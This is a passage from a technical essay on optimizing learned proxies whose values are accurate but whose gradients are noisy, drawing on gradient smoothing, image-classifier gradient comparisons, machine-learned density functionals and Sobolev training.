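For fields with other kernels, the effect of smoothing can be calculated from the power spectrum. Smoothing multiplies the power at angular frequency ω by exp(−b²ω²), which removes the short waves that dominate the slope. In the sine wave example, b = 0.1 leaves 99.5 percent of the height of sin x and reduces 0.1 sin 100x by a factor of about 10²². The random error retains 7 percent of its variance because it also contains some long waves, which smoothing cannot separate from the target.

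A wider average removes more of the error but also flattens the target. The next table gives the correlation between the gradient of the smoothed proxy and the gradient of the unsmoothed target at the same point.

| Width b | Correlation with the target's own gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.81 |

The best width is about 0.2, which is twenty times the error's correlation length and a fifth of the target's. At that width the proxy has 0.27 local maxima per unit length instead of 27, almost the same as the target, so climbs rarely end early. The correlation stays above 0.95 for widths from 0.1 to 0.5, so rough estimates of the two correlation lengths are enough to choose b.

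Smoothing cannot correct an error that varies over the same distances as the target. In the earlier example of an error with two scales, averaging over b = 0.1 removes almost all of the fine part, but the gradient correlation only rises to 0.958. No other width raises it noticeably further, because smoothing shrinks the broad part of the error along with the target.

### The cost in many dimensions

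Changing each of n coordinates by a random amount of size b moves the point a distance of about b√n. When n is large, a width b that works in one dimension can therefore put the samples far outside the hill the optimizer is climbing. The middle columns of the table use b = 0.1 throughout. The last column uses b = 0.1/√n, which keeps the distance at about 0.1.

| Coordinates n | Distance moved with b = 0.1 | Target variance kept with b = 0.1 | Error variance kept with b = 0.1/√n |
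|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 91% | 0.00002% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 10 | practically none | practically none |

If b shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the target keeps 99 percent of its variance in every row, and the error keeps even less of its variance than it does on a line. For large n, the fraction of variance kept is close to exp(−r²/ℓ²), where r = b√n is the distance moved. At r = 0.1, this fraction is 0.99 for the target and about 10⁻⁴³ for the error.

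In many dimensions, excessive smoothing mainly shrinks the gradient and only secondarily degrades its direction. With b = 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, the exact gradient of the smoothed proxy would still have a correlation of 0.78 with the target's gradient, but it would be less than 10⁻²¹ times as long, so no feasible number of samples could detect it.

These figures assume an exact average, whereas an optimizer has to estimate it from a limited number of points. Suppose it averages the gradients of U at m points around x that are far apart compared with ℓ_W and close together compared with ℓ_V. The target's gradient is nearly the same at all of them. The error's gradients are unrelated, so averaging divides their variance by m. The correlation becomes

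1/√(1 + ε²s²/m),

for any large number of coordinates. In the running example ε²s² is 100, which gives the following correlations.

| Gradients averaged m | Correlation with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

If the error's correlation length were ten times shorter, the optimizer would need to average a hundred times as many gradients for the same result. That may be acceptable when each evaluation of the proxy is quick, but if each one takes a long simulation, it may be better to use fewer samples and accept a worse direction.

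### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are optimizers that follow the gradient of a smoothed function using only its values. U_b(x) is an integral of U weighted by a Gaussian density centred on x, so one can differentiate the density instead of U. This gives

∇U_b(x) = E[z U(x + bz)]/b.

In practice the optimizer draws m random changes z, reads U at x + bz and x − bz for each, multiplies each z by the difference between the two readings, and averages. It then moves x in the resulting direction. Changes that raised the proxy pull x towards them and changes that lowered it push x away. (The policy gradients used in training language models average a reward over sampled answers in a related way.)

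The method never uses the slope of U, so a very steep error does it no special harm. Each pair of readings compares the proxy at two points a distance h = 2b√n apart, and the analysis of longer steps applies. If V is nearly linear over that distance and the error's values at the two points are unrelated, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the target's gradient is approximately

1/√(1 + (n/m)(1 + 2ε²ℓ_V²/h²)).

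The factor n/m outside the inner bracket arises because each pair measures the slope along only one random direction in n dimensions. Even a perfect proxy therefore needs about n pairs for a cosine of 0.71. The error adds the term 2ε²ℓ_V²/h². At h = √2 εℓ_V, target and error contribute equally to a change in U, so this term equals 1 and the number of pairs needed doubles. At h = 0.5 in the running example, the error increases that number by only 8 percent.

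In 10,000 dimensions, reaching a cosine of about 0.7 therefore takes about 10,800 pairs of values, or 21,600 readings, compared with 100 averaged gradients. Averaging gradients is far more efficient here if the proxy provides them. But the number of gradients needed grows with s², while the number of readings does not depend on s. If the error were a hundred times finer, averaging would take a million gradients, and an evolution strategy would still need about 21,600 readings.

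The width also determines which gradient the method estimates. *An Educated Guess* (2026) measures the angle between such estimates and the exact gradient in small image classifiers, where x is the list of weights in one layer and each estimate uses up to 4,096 random changes. The changes have a scale of 0.0001 and do little smoothing, because they are meant to recover the exact gradient of the function, including any fine structure.

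### Gradients of image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and gives a probability for each category. The gradient of a category's score with respect to the picture describes how a small change to each pixel would affect that score. Since about 2016, researchers have compared these gradients across classifiers, mainly to learn why different models make the same mistakes on altered pictures. Two accurate classifiers give similar answers, so comparing their gradients tests whether functions with similar values also have similar slopes.

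Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared the gradients of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two models' gradients was 0.03 to 0.04 when both were ResNets, which share a basic design, and 0.01 to 0.02 otherwise. Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as almost orthogonal. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.003 or less in magnitude. The agreement is therefore slight but probably real, although correlations between neighbouring pixels make chance agreement larger than 0.003.

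Liu and colleagues took a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the region where each of the same five models still gave the right label. One axis of the plane was the gradient of a model called VGG-16, and the other was a random direction. The boundaries of the five regions nearly coincided. VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the photograph that the other regions lacked, which looks like an error with a short correlation length. This evidence comes from one plane through one photograph.

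Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) give better evidence in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, because they measured agreement in both predictions and gradients for the same pairs of models. They then trained the larger model of each pair a little further so that its output probabilities moved closer to the smaller model's. The table also gives the average length of the larger model's gradient on unaltered pictures.

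| Pair of models | Same prediction | Cosine between gradients | Length of the larger model's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | 80.7% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| The same pair after further training | 82.4% | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| ViT-B and ViT-T | 78.9% | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| The same pair after further training | 85.0% | 0.063 | 0.029 |

Before the further training, each pair agreed on about four predictions in five, and their gradients were 87 to 89 degrees apart. The training more than doubled the cosine between the gradients, seemingly in part because the larger model's gradient became shorter. If training had only removed components perpendicular to the smaller model's gradient, this shortening alone would have raised the cosines to roughly 0.075 and 0.054, which accounts for more than half of the increase in each case. The number of matching predictions hardly changed for the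 ResNets, so it would have been a poor measure of the improvement in their gradients.

A second classifier is an imperfect substitute for the target because it has its own errors. Suppose both models were the same function V plus independent errors of equal steepness. The covariance between their slopes would come from V alone, while both variances would include an error, so the cosine between the models would be ρ₁² instead of ρ₁. A cosine of 0.04 between two classifiers would then mean that each had a cosine of 0.2 with V. But models trained on the same photographs probably share some errors, which would make them agree with each other more than with the truth. The measurements alone can't separate the two effects. Similar training also doesn't guarantee similar gradients. In *FlyHack* (2026), the average cosine was 0.14 among 50 models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system, but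 −0.08 among conventional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The negative average comes from only six ordered pairs.

#### How quickly the gradients change

To show that the error varies over short distances, one has to compare a model's gradients at neighbouring pictures; a low cosine is not enough. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found a reason to expect rapid variation in deep networks of rectifiers, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The slope of such a network is a sum over the paths whose units are all active. If a unit that is active at one input has an even chance of being active at another, a path through L layers that is active at the first input remains active at the second with probability 1/2^L. The two slopes share that fraction of their terms, so their correlation is also 1/2^L,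 or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with a single number as input and calculated the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, which has no correlation between neighbouring points. The slopes of ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, kept much more structure. With suitable scaling, the predicted correlation for 100 layers was 0.7. These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns. The results show how a network's design can produce slopes with a very short correlation length, but they don't establish that a trained classifier has such slopes.

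In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) randomly changed each pixel of a picture by about 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the usual scale, and calculated the cosine between a trained model's gradients before and after. The average cosine ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 for eight standard ImageNet models, with 0.64 for ResNet-50, and from 0.98 to 1.00 for three models trained on pictures deliberately altered to mislead them. If the correlation between gradients fell off as a squared exponential, a cosine of 0.64 would put the correlation length of ResNet-50's gradient at about the size of that one random change.

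These measurements do not need a second classifier, because people know something about the target at this scale. A change of one brightness step per pixel is practically invisible and does not alter what a photograph shows. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that gradients can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a person and that the model classifies the same way. The rapidly varying part of the gradient is therefore very probably error. A stable gradient could still be wrong if the error is smooth.

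#### Averaging over nearby pictures

If much of a classifier's gradient is short-range error, averaging the gradient over nearby pictures should make it agree better with other classifiers' gradients. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 brightness steps, averaged one model's gradient over m noisy copies, and calculated its cosine with another model's unaveraged gradient. Averaging raised the cosine, and increasing m raised it further, both for two models of similar design and for two of different designs. The formula for averaged gradients predicts this pattern. It also implies a ceiling, because averaging one model's gradient leaves the error in the other's. In the model of a shared function with independent errors, the cosine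 could rise from ρ₁² to at most ρ₁, for instance from 0.02 to 0.14.

Wu and colleagues also split the gradient of one model, ResNet-34, at a single picture into a part along the averaged gradient and a part perpendicular to it. A small change to the picture in either direction altered ResNet-34's answer. A second model, DenseNet-121, changed its answer after a small move along the averaged gradient, but not even after a large move along the perpendicular part. For this picture at least, averaging separated slopes that the two models shared from slopes specific to ResNet-34.

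Wu and colleagues also found a best width, but they judged it by how often changes computed on one model altered the answers of another. It was about 15 brightness steps for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. They measured the cosine only at a width of 15, so the best width for gradient agreement could be different. Their explanation of the optimum matches the smoothing formulas, in that a narrow average leaves the fine structure in place and a wide one distorts the gradient. Fifteen steps is well above the single step over which Jiang and Chen found large changes in standard models' gradients. People who use averaged gradients to show which pixels matter to a classifier choose similar widths. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends 5 to 20 percent of the brightness range, or about 13 to 51 steps, and roughly 50 samples.

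Averaging should help less when a gradient is already stable, and Jiang and Chen found some evidence for this. They averaged gradients over randomly resized and shifted copies of 500 pictures and measured how well the signs of the averaged gradients matched those of other models' gradients. For a standard ResNet-50, agreement rose slightly, by 0.005, and it rose with all three of the other models. For the three models with stable gradients, it fell by less than 0.001 on average, and most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts the gradient in every model but removes noise only from gradients that are noisy. They present this only as a possible explanation because resizing is more complicated than adding noise.

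Two classifiers may also agree better because they are given the same picture, rather than because they share a target. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied noise averaging to a classifier of crop diseases and mapped the pixels that mattered in 40 pictures from the apple categories. Replacing the final layer's weights with random numbers destroyed what that layer had learned, yet the new maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals. The correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.32 only after earlier layers were randomized too. The averaged maps depended largely on the outlines and textures of the picture itself. Nobody can calculate the gradient of the correct answer to check whether this explains the agreement between two classifiers.

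## Learned energy functionals with accurate values and unusable derivatives

Quantum chemistry offers a cleaner test than image classification, because researchers can calculate the target's exact gradient at the points they care about. Since 2011 they have trained several models that predict energies almost perfectly but lead an optimizer to meaningless answers. Some models from 2025 and 2026 avoid this, and the changes that made them work help show where the error lay.

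### Finding a ground state by descent

A molecule's ground state is its state of lowest energy. Calculating it from the Schrödinger equation requires a function of the positions of all the electrons at once, and the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory works instead with the electron density, the number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (Akashi, Sogal and Burke, 2025) explains the theorems of Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn that justify this. For given positions of the nuclei, there is a functional, a rule that turns a whole function into one number, that assigns an energy to every density. The density with the lowest energy is that of the ground state.

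For particles on a line that do not repel each other, the energy of a density D(r) is

E[D] = T[D] + ∫ P(r) D(r) dr.

Here P(r) is the potential, the energy that a particle has because of its position r. The second term is therefore easy to calculate. The kinetic energy, T, is harder because nobody has a practical formula that works for densities in general. The most widely used method, due to Kohn and Sham, avoids this problem by calculating a separate function, called an orbital, for each electron. Its computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes eight times as long. An accurate functional for T would make these orbitals unnecessary, and chemists call this approach orbital-free.

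On a computer, a density is a list of values at grid points, so it plays the part of the point x, with one coordinate per grid point. The functional derivative δT/δD(r) is the gradient of T, apart from a factor for the grid spacing. It gives the rate at which T changes when one adds a little density at r. To find the ground state, one starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the density against the derivative of E, keeping the number of particles fixed. If that derivative were larger at one place than at another, moving density from the first place to the second would lower the energy. At the minimum it must therefore equal the same constant μ everywhere, which gives

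δT/δD(r) = μ − P(r).

The target is −E, since the goal is a low energy, and the proxy is the same expression with a learned T. The potential term is exact, so all the error comes from T. The last equation also makes the derivative easy to check, because at a ground state the exact derivative of T is a constant minus the potential.

### A kinetic energy learned from 100 densities

Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, took one to four non-interacting particles in a box of length 1. They generated 2,000 potentials, each the sum of three Gaussian dips with random depths, widths and positions. For each one they solved the Schrödinger equation and recorded the density at 500 grid points and the kinetic energy. They kept 1,000 examples for testing and fitted a model to a small number of the others. The model is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps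 of width w, one centred on each training density D_j:

T_learned(D) = T̄ Σ α_j exp(−|D − D_j|²/2w²),

where T̄ is the average kinetic energy in the training set and the α_j are the fitted weights.

With one particle and 100 training densities, the mean error was 0.15 kcal/mol on a mean kinetic energy of 3,390 kcal/mol. Chemists usually regard an error of 1 kcal/mol as small enough, and a standard approximation that uses only the density at each point was off by 217 kcal/mol. Comparing the error with the mean energy slightly overstates the accuracy, because no density in this box can have a kinetic energy below about 3,093 kcal/mol. The error is still only about 1/2,000 of the average amount above that minimum.

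Doubling the training set cut the error in the values to 0.03 kcal/mol, but the learned derivative still "oscillates wildly" around the exact one, which is a smooth curve like the potential. Snyder and colleagues report that more data does not improve this.

The oscillations are differences between the components of a single gradient at neighboring grid points along the box. They show that the gradient has large components along changes that add density at one grid point and remove it nearby. The smooth ground states in the data hardly differ from each other in that way. The oscillations do not show how quickly the gradient changes when the density changes, which is what the error's correlation length describes.

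Snyder and colleagues therefore restricted the descent to directions in which the training densities differ. At each step they took the 30 training densities nearest to the current one and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. With one particle, the first five directions accounted for 99.98 percent of the variance among these neighbours. They projected the derivative of the energy onto these five directions and took a small step downhill. After the projection, the learned derivative agreed closely with the exact one.

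The descent now ended near the right density, but the mean error in the kinetic energy was 3.0 kcal/mol, 20 times the error at exact densities. The mean error after descent was 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 kcal/mol for two, three and four particles. Different starting points led to slightly different final densities, and the one with the lowest learned energy was not the most accurate. This suggests that the learned energy still had several shallow false minima.

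Some growth in the error is normal. In *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (Li, Snyder and colleagues, 2018), the error of the local approximation rises from 217 to 1,903 kcal/mol when it is also used to find the density. The kinetic energy error can also be much larger than the total energy error, because the total energy is flat near the minimum, so a small error in the density changes the kinetic and potential energies by nearly opposite amounts. With Li and colleagues' refined method, the mean error for one particle and 100 training densities rose from 0.13 to 1.4 kcal/mol for the kinetic energy, but only to 0.41 for the total energy.

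#### Why the derivative was noisy

Li and colleagues attribute the noise to directions that the data never cover. Nine numbers determine each potential, so all the ground-state densities lie on a curved surface of at most nine dimensions within a 500-dimensional space. The training data show how the kinetic energy changes along this surface, but not how it changes in directions that leave it. Each of these directions adds some error to the derivative, and the total is large. Ordinary gradient descent follows that error off the surface within a few steps, into a region where the model has no data.

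A representation with fewer coordinates can keep the same information. When Li and colleagues stored the densities at about ten grid points instead of 500, the model's errors hardly changed at exact densities or after projected descent.

They also varied the number of directions kept in the projection. The table gives the mean error in the kinetic energy for one particle, in kcal/mol, and the share of searches that converged. All results use the 20 nearest training densities.

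| Directions kept | 40 training densities | 100 training densities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 (100%) | 3.2 (100%) |
| 4 | 15 (100%) | 1.4 (100%) |
| 5 | 130 (27%) | 1.3 (100%) |
| 6 | not given | 2.1 (100%) |

With 40 training densities, adding a fifth direction made most searches fail. With 100, the method could use five or six, and adding a seventh made many searches fail. More data therefore improved the derivative, but only along a few directions at a time, which is hard to see in a plot of all 500 components.

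### Neural networks that descend below the true minimum

The trouble also arose with a much larger training set. In *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization*, Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022) used about 120,000 examples to learn the kinetic energy of a single atom on a line, in a random potential like the one a laser speckle pattern produces. They trained convolutional networks, which pass a density through several layers of sliding filters, on ground-state densities and kinetic energies alone.

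They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. If the average error is close to zero, R² is 1 − ε², where ε is the amplitude ratio. Two standard networks reached 0.99996 and 0.99991 on new ground states, so their errors were 0.6 and 0.9 percent of the target's standard deviation.

Costa and colleagues then ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of 500 new potentials. With the standard networks, the average error in the energy first fell and then rose, so a user would have had to stop at the right step without knowing which one it was. The densities developed large spurious ripples, and the learned energies fell well below the true minimum. No density has a true energy below that of the ground state, so the entire shortfall must be error in the functional.

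Costa and colleagues avoided this by modifying the network. Each layer of a standard network has many filters, called channels, and passes all of their outputs to the next layer. They added a step that averages the outputs over all the channels and passes on only the average. The modified networks had an R² of about 0.9997, so their errors were about three times as large as those of the best standard network. But descent with 260 channels settled close to the true ground state and stayed there for all 10,000 steps. The average error in the final energy was 0.2 percent, about twice the error at the exact densities.

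Across the five networks, Costa and colleagues found no sign that a higher R² went with better results after descent. Five networks are too few to establish the general relationship, but they do show that a test on exact ground states can rank functionals in the wrong order.

The idea for the modified network came from averaging the predictions of several models. As with averaged gradients, averaging the channels reduces the error's slope if their errors are unrelated. But the channels train together, so their errors may be related. The modified networks also had two blocks of layers instead of three, so the comparison with standard networks doesn't isolate the averaging. The better evidence is that increasing the modified network's channels from 60 to 260 hardly changed R² but made the final energies and densities more accurate and the densities smoother.

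Averaging was not enough when the training densities were too similar. Costa and colleagues also tried potentials with three Gaussian dips, as Snyder and colleagues had. Descent became unstable again in a box of length 1 with hard walls, where the densities varied little between potentials, but it worked in a box of length 6, where they varied more. Even in the longer box, the mean error in the kinetic energy rose from 0.5 kcal/mol at exact densities to 10.7 after descent, a factor of 21, although the total energy was accurate to within about 0.14 percent.

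### Short distances or uncovered directions

The results so far have two possible explanations. The error may vary over short distances everywhere, as in the running example. Or it may vary slowly among the ground states and be steep only in directions that lead away from them. A kernel can describe both cases if it has a separate correlation length for each coordinate:

K(h) = σ² exp(−½ Σ h_i²/ℓ_i²).

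Each coordinate then has its own scale ratio s_i and its own gradient correlation, 1/√(1 + ε²s_i²).

Suppose the density has 500 coordinates and the ground states vary along only five of them. The target has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation length of 1 along every coordinate, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.01. Over a wide range of ground states, the value correlation is 0.99995 in every row of the table.

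| Error's length along the 5 covered coordinates | Error's length along the other 495 | Gradient correlation, all 500 | Gradient correlation after projection onto the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Projection repairs the gradient if the error is steep only along the uncovered coordinates, and makes no difference to the correlation if the error is steep everywhere. If the error is steep only along the covered coordinates, projection makes the gradient worse because it keeps the bad components and discards the good ones.

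The learned and exact derivatives agree closely after projection, which is therefore good evidence that most of the noise in the functional of Snyder and colleagues came from directions the training densities didn't cover. The width of the fitted bumps also supports this conclusion. With 100 training densities, Li and colleagues found a best width of 1.6, while no two densities in the data were more than 0.9 apart. A sum of such broad bumps can vary over short distances only if its weights are large and nearly cancel. The weights were around a million in size, some positive and some negative, so the width alone doesn't rule out short-distance variation as a source of the noise.

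Differentiating each bump gives a multiple of D_j − D, so the learned derivative is a weighted sum of the differences between the training densities and D. It has no component in directions where no training density differs from D, so its wild oscillations must come from directions in which the training densities differ slightly.

If densities typically differ by τ along some direction, a model whose values are wrong by a can have a slope in that direction that is wrong by roughly a/τ. In the one-particle data, the first principal direction contained 65 percent of the variance and the seventh about 0.002 percent. The standard deviation of the densities was therefore nearly 200 times smaller along the seventh direction, so the same error in values allowed a slope error nearly 200 times larger. This fits the finding that searches began to fail when the projection included seven directions.

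The two explanations therefore differ in degree. Accurate values limit how steep the error can be over distances comparable to the spread of the data, which varies greatly by direction. If the data barely cover a direction, the error can have a short correlation length along it without affecting any test on ground states.

The evidence from neural networks is more mixed. The failure in the small box suggests poor coverage, since the same network design worked when the densities varied more. The success of channel averaging fits either explanation, because a smoother network could have a smaller slope error in every direction. A more direct test would compare a network's derivatives at neighbouring ground states, as Jiang and Chen did with pictures.

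The kernel assumes that the error has the same typical size everywhere, so it describes the gradient near the data but not what happens when descent leaves the data. For example, if all the data have y = 0, the error W(x, y) = 5y is zero on the data but has a slope of 5 along y and grows without limit away from them. The bound on the harm from a small error holds only if the error is small along the whole descent path, which a test on ground states does not check.

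Projection keeps the search near the training densities. If the true ground-state density of a new molecule differs from them in a direction that the projection removes, the search cannot reach it.

### Functionals that converge

Orbital-free functionals for real molecules had the same problem until recently. M-OFDFT, a neural network functional from 2024, predicted energies accurately for QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules. But following its gradient led to unphysical densities, so its developers needed a procedure for choosing an intermediate step as the answer. In *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning*, Remme, Kaczun and colleagues (2025) plotted M-OFDFT's energy for one molecule and found a saddle point where there should have been a minimum.

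The training data for M-OFDFT came from ordinary Kohn–Sham calculations. These improve a density step by step, and each step supplies a density with its energy and gradient. The steps approach the ground state quickly, so nearly all the training densities lie close to it, with gaps further out. Remme and colleagues added a random disturbance to the potential at each step, which kept the calculation from settling and spread the densities much more evenly around the ground state. They trained their functional, STRUCTURES25, on the energies and gradients at these densities.

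With STRUCTURES25, descent converged for all of the roughly 13,000 test molecules in QM9, with a mean energy error of 0.64 millihartrees (0.40 kcal/mol). When Remme and colleagues trained the same network without the disturbances, descent failed to converge for 28 percent of molecules, and the energy error rose to 4.12 millihartrees. They gave this version more passes through its data because it had fewer training examples. Both versions learned from gradients, so the improvement also depended on having gradients at densities like those that descent passes through.

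Even with STRUCTURES25, convergence depended on the starting guess. In a sample of 1,000 molecules, all searches converged from either of two good guesses, but only 79 percent did from a cruder guess about twice as far from the ground state.

Convergence also depended on the design of the network. In *Orbital-Free Surrogate Functionals Yield Transferable Interatomic Potentials and Electron Densities*, Wagner, Ickler and colleagues (2026) retrained STRUCTURES25 with two more powerful networks, and neither version converged. For one of them, eSEN, they calculated the second derivatives at the true ground state of a randomly chosen molecule. The learned energy curved downwards in some directions, so the true ground state was not a minimum. Since second derivatives are more sensitive to fine-scale error than gradients, a network can have fairly accurate gradients and still lack a minimum in the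 right place.

Remme and Hamprecht (2026), in *Surrogate Functionals for Machine-Learned Orbital-Free Density Functional Theory*, stopped requiring the learned energy to be correct away from the ground state. They required only that descent reach the right density. If x is the list of numbers that describes the current density and x* describes the true ground state, their training penalizes the network whenever

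|x − η∇U(x) − x*| > β|x − x*|,

where U is the learned energy, now to be minimized, and β is 0.9. A step of descent must therefore remove at least a tenth of the remaining distance. If this holds at every step, 50 steps reduce the distance to about half a percent of its initial value. The condition can be checked at any density as long as the ground state is known, so training requires no energies or gradients from elsewhere.

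Remme and Hamprecht also chose the training densities by running the optimizer during training. Each time a molecule came up, they trained the network at the molecule's current density, moved that density one step downhill and stored the result for next time. They had first tried random points around the ground state, but this left what they call loopholes. A network could learn the directions that describe electrons close to the nuclei but not those that describe chemical bonds. A penalty based on the angle of the gradient was then small at most sampled points, although descent still failed along the directions the network had not learned.

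The resulting proxy has good gradients, but its energies have no physical meaning. Wagner and colleagues added penalties that fix the energy at the ground state and keep it within realistic limits elsewhere. The table compares the results on QM9, with energy errors in millihartrees.

| Functional | Densities used in training | Descent converges | Energy error | Density error (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
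| M-OFDFT | Ordinary Kohn–Sham steps | Not reliably | 1.37 | 2.7 |
| STRUCTURES25 without disturbances | Ordinary Kohn–Sham steps | 72% of molecules | 4.12 | 11 |
| STRUCTURES25 | Disturbed Kohn–Sham steps | All test molecules | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Remme and Hamprecht | The optimizer's own path | Yes | None | 1.2 |
| Wagner and colleagues, best network | The optimizer's own path and ground states | Yes | 0.125 | 0.15 |

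Part of the improvement in the last row comes from a more powerful network, and the molecules selected also differed slightly. The effect of training on convergence is clearer because Wagner and colleagues trained eSEN by both methods. It converged with their method but not with the STRUCTURES25 method. With their method, the energy also curved upwards in every direction at the ground state they examined.

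The approach has also spread from molecules to atomic nuclei. *Self-consistent orbital-free nuclear density functional theory* (2026) fits a functional to both values and derivatives, using nuclei with up to 80 protons and neutrons. Descent on that functional then reproduces the radius and shell structure of a nucleus with 140.

*All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (Ickler, Hermann and Hamprecht, 2026) trained a functional for crystals on energies and gradients away from the ground state. On 6,211 test crystals, the mean energy error was 0.255 millihartrees per atom at the reference density and 0.254 after descent from a rough guess. Descent therefore did not increase the mean error, whereas it multiplied the kinetic energy error of Snyder and colleagues' functional by 20.

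Energies alone are a weak test here because the total energy is flat near its minimum. *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026) also notes, for a different kind of functional, that a density error changes the energy only to second order. But Ickler and colleagues also checked the densities and found that descent brought the density closer to the reference for every crystal, reducing the average error from 6.7 to 0.4 percent of the electron count.

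Some of this success may be due to the optimizer. Ickler and colleagues used a regularized form of descent with eSEN, the network that had failed on molecules after similar training. They caution that their convergence test does not show that the energy has stopped changing in every direction.

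## Training a proxy to match gradients

Most of the energy functionals that converge were trained on gradients as well as energies. To see why this helps, suppose a proxy's error contains a wave W(x) = a sin kx, with amplitude a and angular frequency k. Training reduces a loss, typically the average squared error at the training points. Over many wavelengths, this wave adds a²/2 to a loss on values and a²k²/2 to a loss on slopes.

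| Error W | Loss on values | Loss on slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 sin x | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 sin x | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 sin 100x | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.001 sin 100x | 0.0000005 | 0.005 |

Replacing an error of 0.2 sin x with one of 0.1 sin 100x would lower the loss on values, even though it makes the error 50 times steeper. A loss on slopes, by contrast, hardly penalizes slow waves and does not penalize a constant error at all. A constant error does not affect gradient ascent either, which fits the simulation by Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen, where training the proxy on gradients reversed the result. But people also need accurate values, for example to choose between the peaks that several climbs have reached.

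### Sobolev training

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, fitted values and derivatives together. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. With a weight λ on the gradients, the loss is the average over the training points of

[U(x) − V(x)]² + λ|∇U(x) − ∇V(x)|².

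The wave a sin kx adds a²(1 + λk²)/2 to this loss. If training reduces this contribution to L, the wave's slope stays below √(2L/λ) at every k. For L = 0.005 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.1. For the same L, a loss on values alone would allow a slope of up to 0.1k, which is 10 at k = 100.

The weight λ has units of length squared, so the balance between the two terms depends on the units of x. In one dimension, setting λ to the square of the target's correlation length gives the target's values and slopes equal weight.

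Gradients also supply more data per point. A cubic curve has four coefficients, so it can be determined from its values at four points, or from its values and slopes at two. Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks on seven standard test functions for optimizers, using 20, 100 or 10,000 points, and measured the error in values at new points. Sobolev training reduced the error on six of the functions, often by orders of magnitude, and helped most when data were scarce.

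The exception was Ackley's function, which has many small bumps. With few training points, Sobolev training did worse on it than ordinary training, but with many it did better. A slope describes the target only over about one correlation length, so if the training points lie further apart than the bumps, their slopes mostly reflect the bumps rather than the function's broad shape.

Exact gradients are easy to get when the target is a neural network. Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played three Atari games, and the imitation was closer when the training also matched derivatives. To save computation, they compared derivatives along random directions instead of calculating every component.

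The last experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues is less favourable to gradients. They divided an image classifier into parts that trained separately. At each boundary, a small module predicted the classifier's final loss, and the part below followed the gradient of that prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the classifier reached 93.5 percent accuracy when the modules learned from values and gradients, 93.2 percent with values alone and 88.5 percent with gradients alone. Gradients alone did worst even though the lower parts used only the modules' gradients. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that training on values also pushes the lower parts to produce more useful features, so the experiment does not isolate the accuracy of the gradients.

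A low loss at the training points does not guarantee accurate gradients between them. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that for any values and gradients given at a finite set of points, there is a ReLU network that matches them. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that training can find a network that fits given values and directional derivatives, if the network is wide enough and the points are far enough apart.

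When training points lie a distance d apart on a line, the error a sin(πx/d) is zero at every point, so a loss on slopes detects it but a loss on values doesn't. The error a sin²(πx/d) has zero value and zero slope at every training point, so Sobolev training, which matches both, can't detect it, even though the error's slope reaches πa/d between the points. Adding slopes therefore halves the shortest error wavelength that can be reliably detected from evenly spaced data.

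### Forces on atoms

Machine-learned force fields predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Chemists use them to simulate how molecules move without repeating a quantum calculation at every step. The force on an atom is minus the derivative of the energy with respect to its position, so a simulation depends directly on the proxy's gradient. Common quantum methods can calculate all the forces with about as much computation as the energy requires, so gradient data is easy to obtain.

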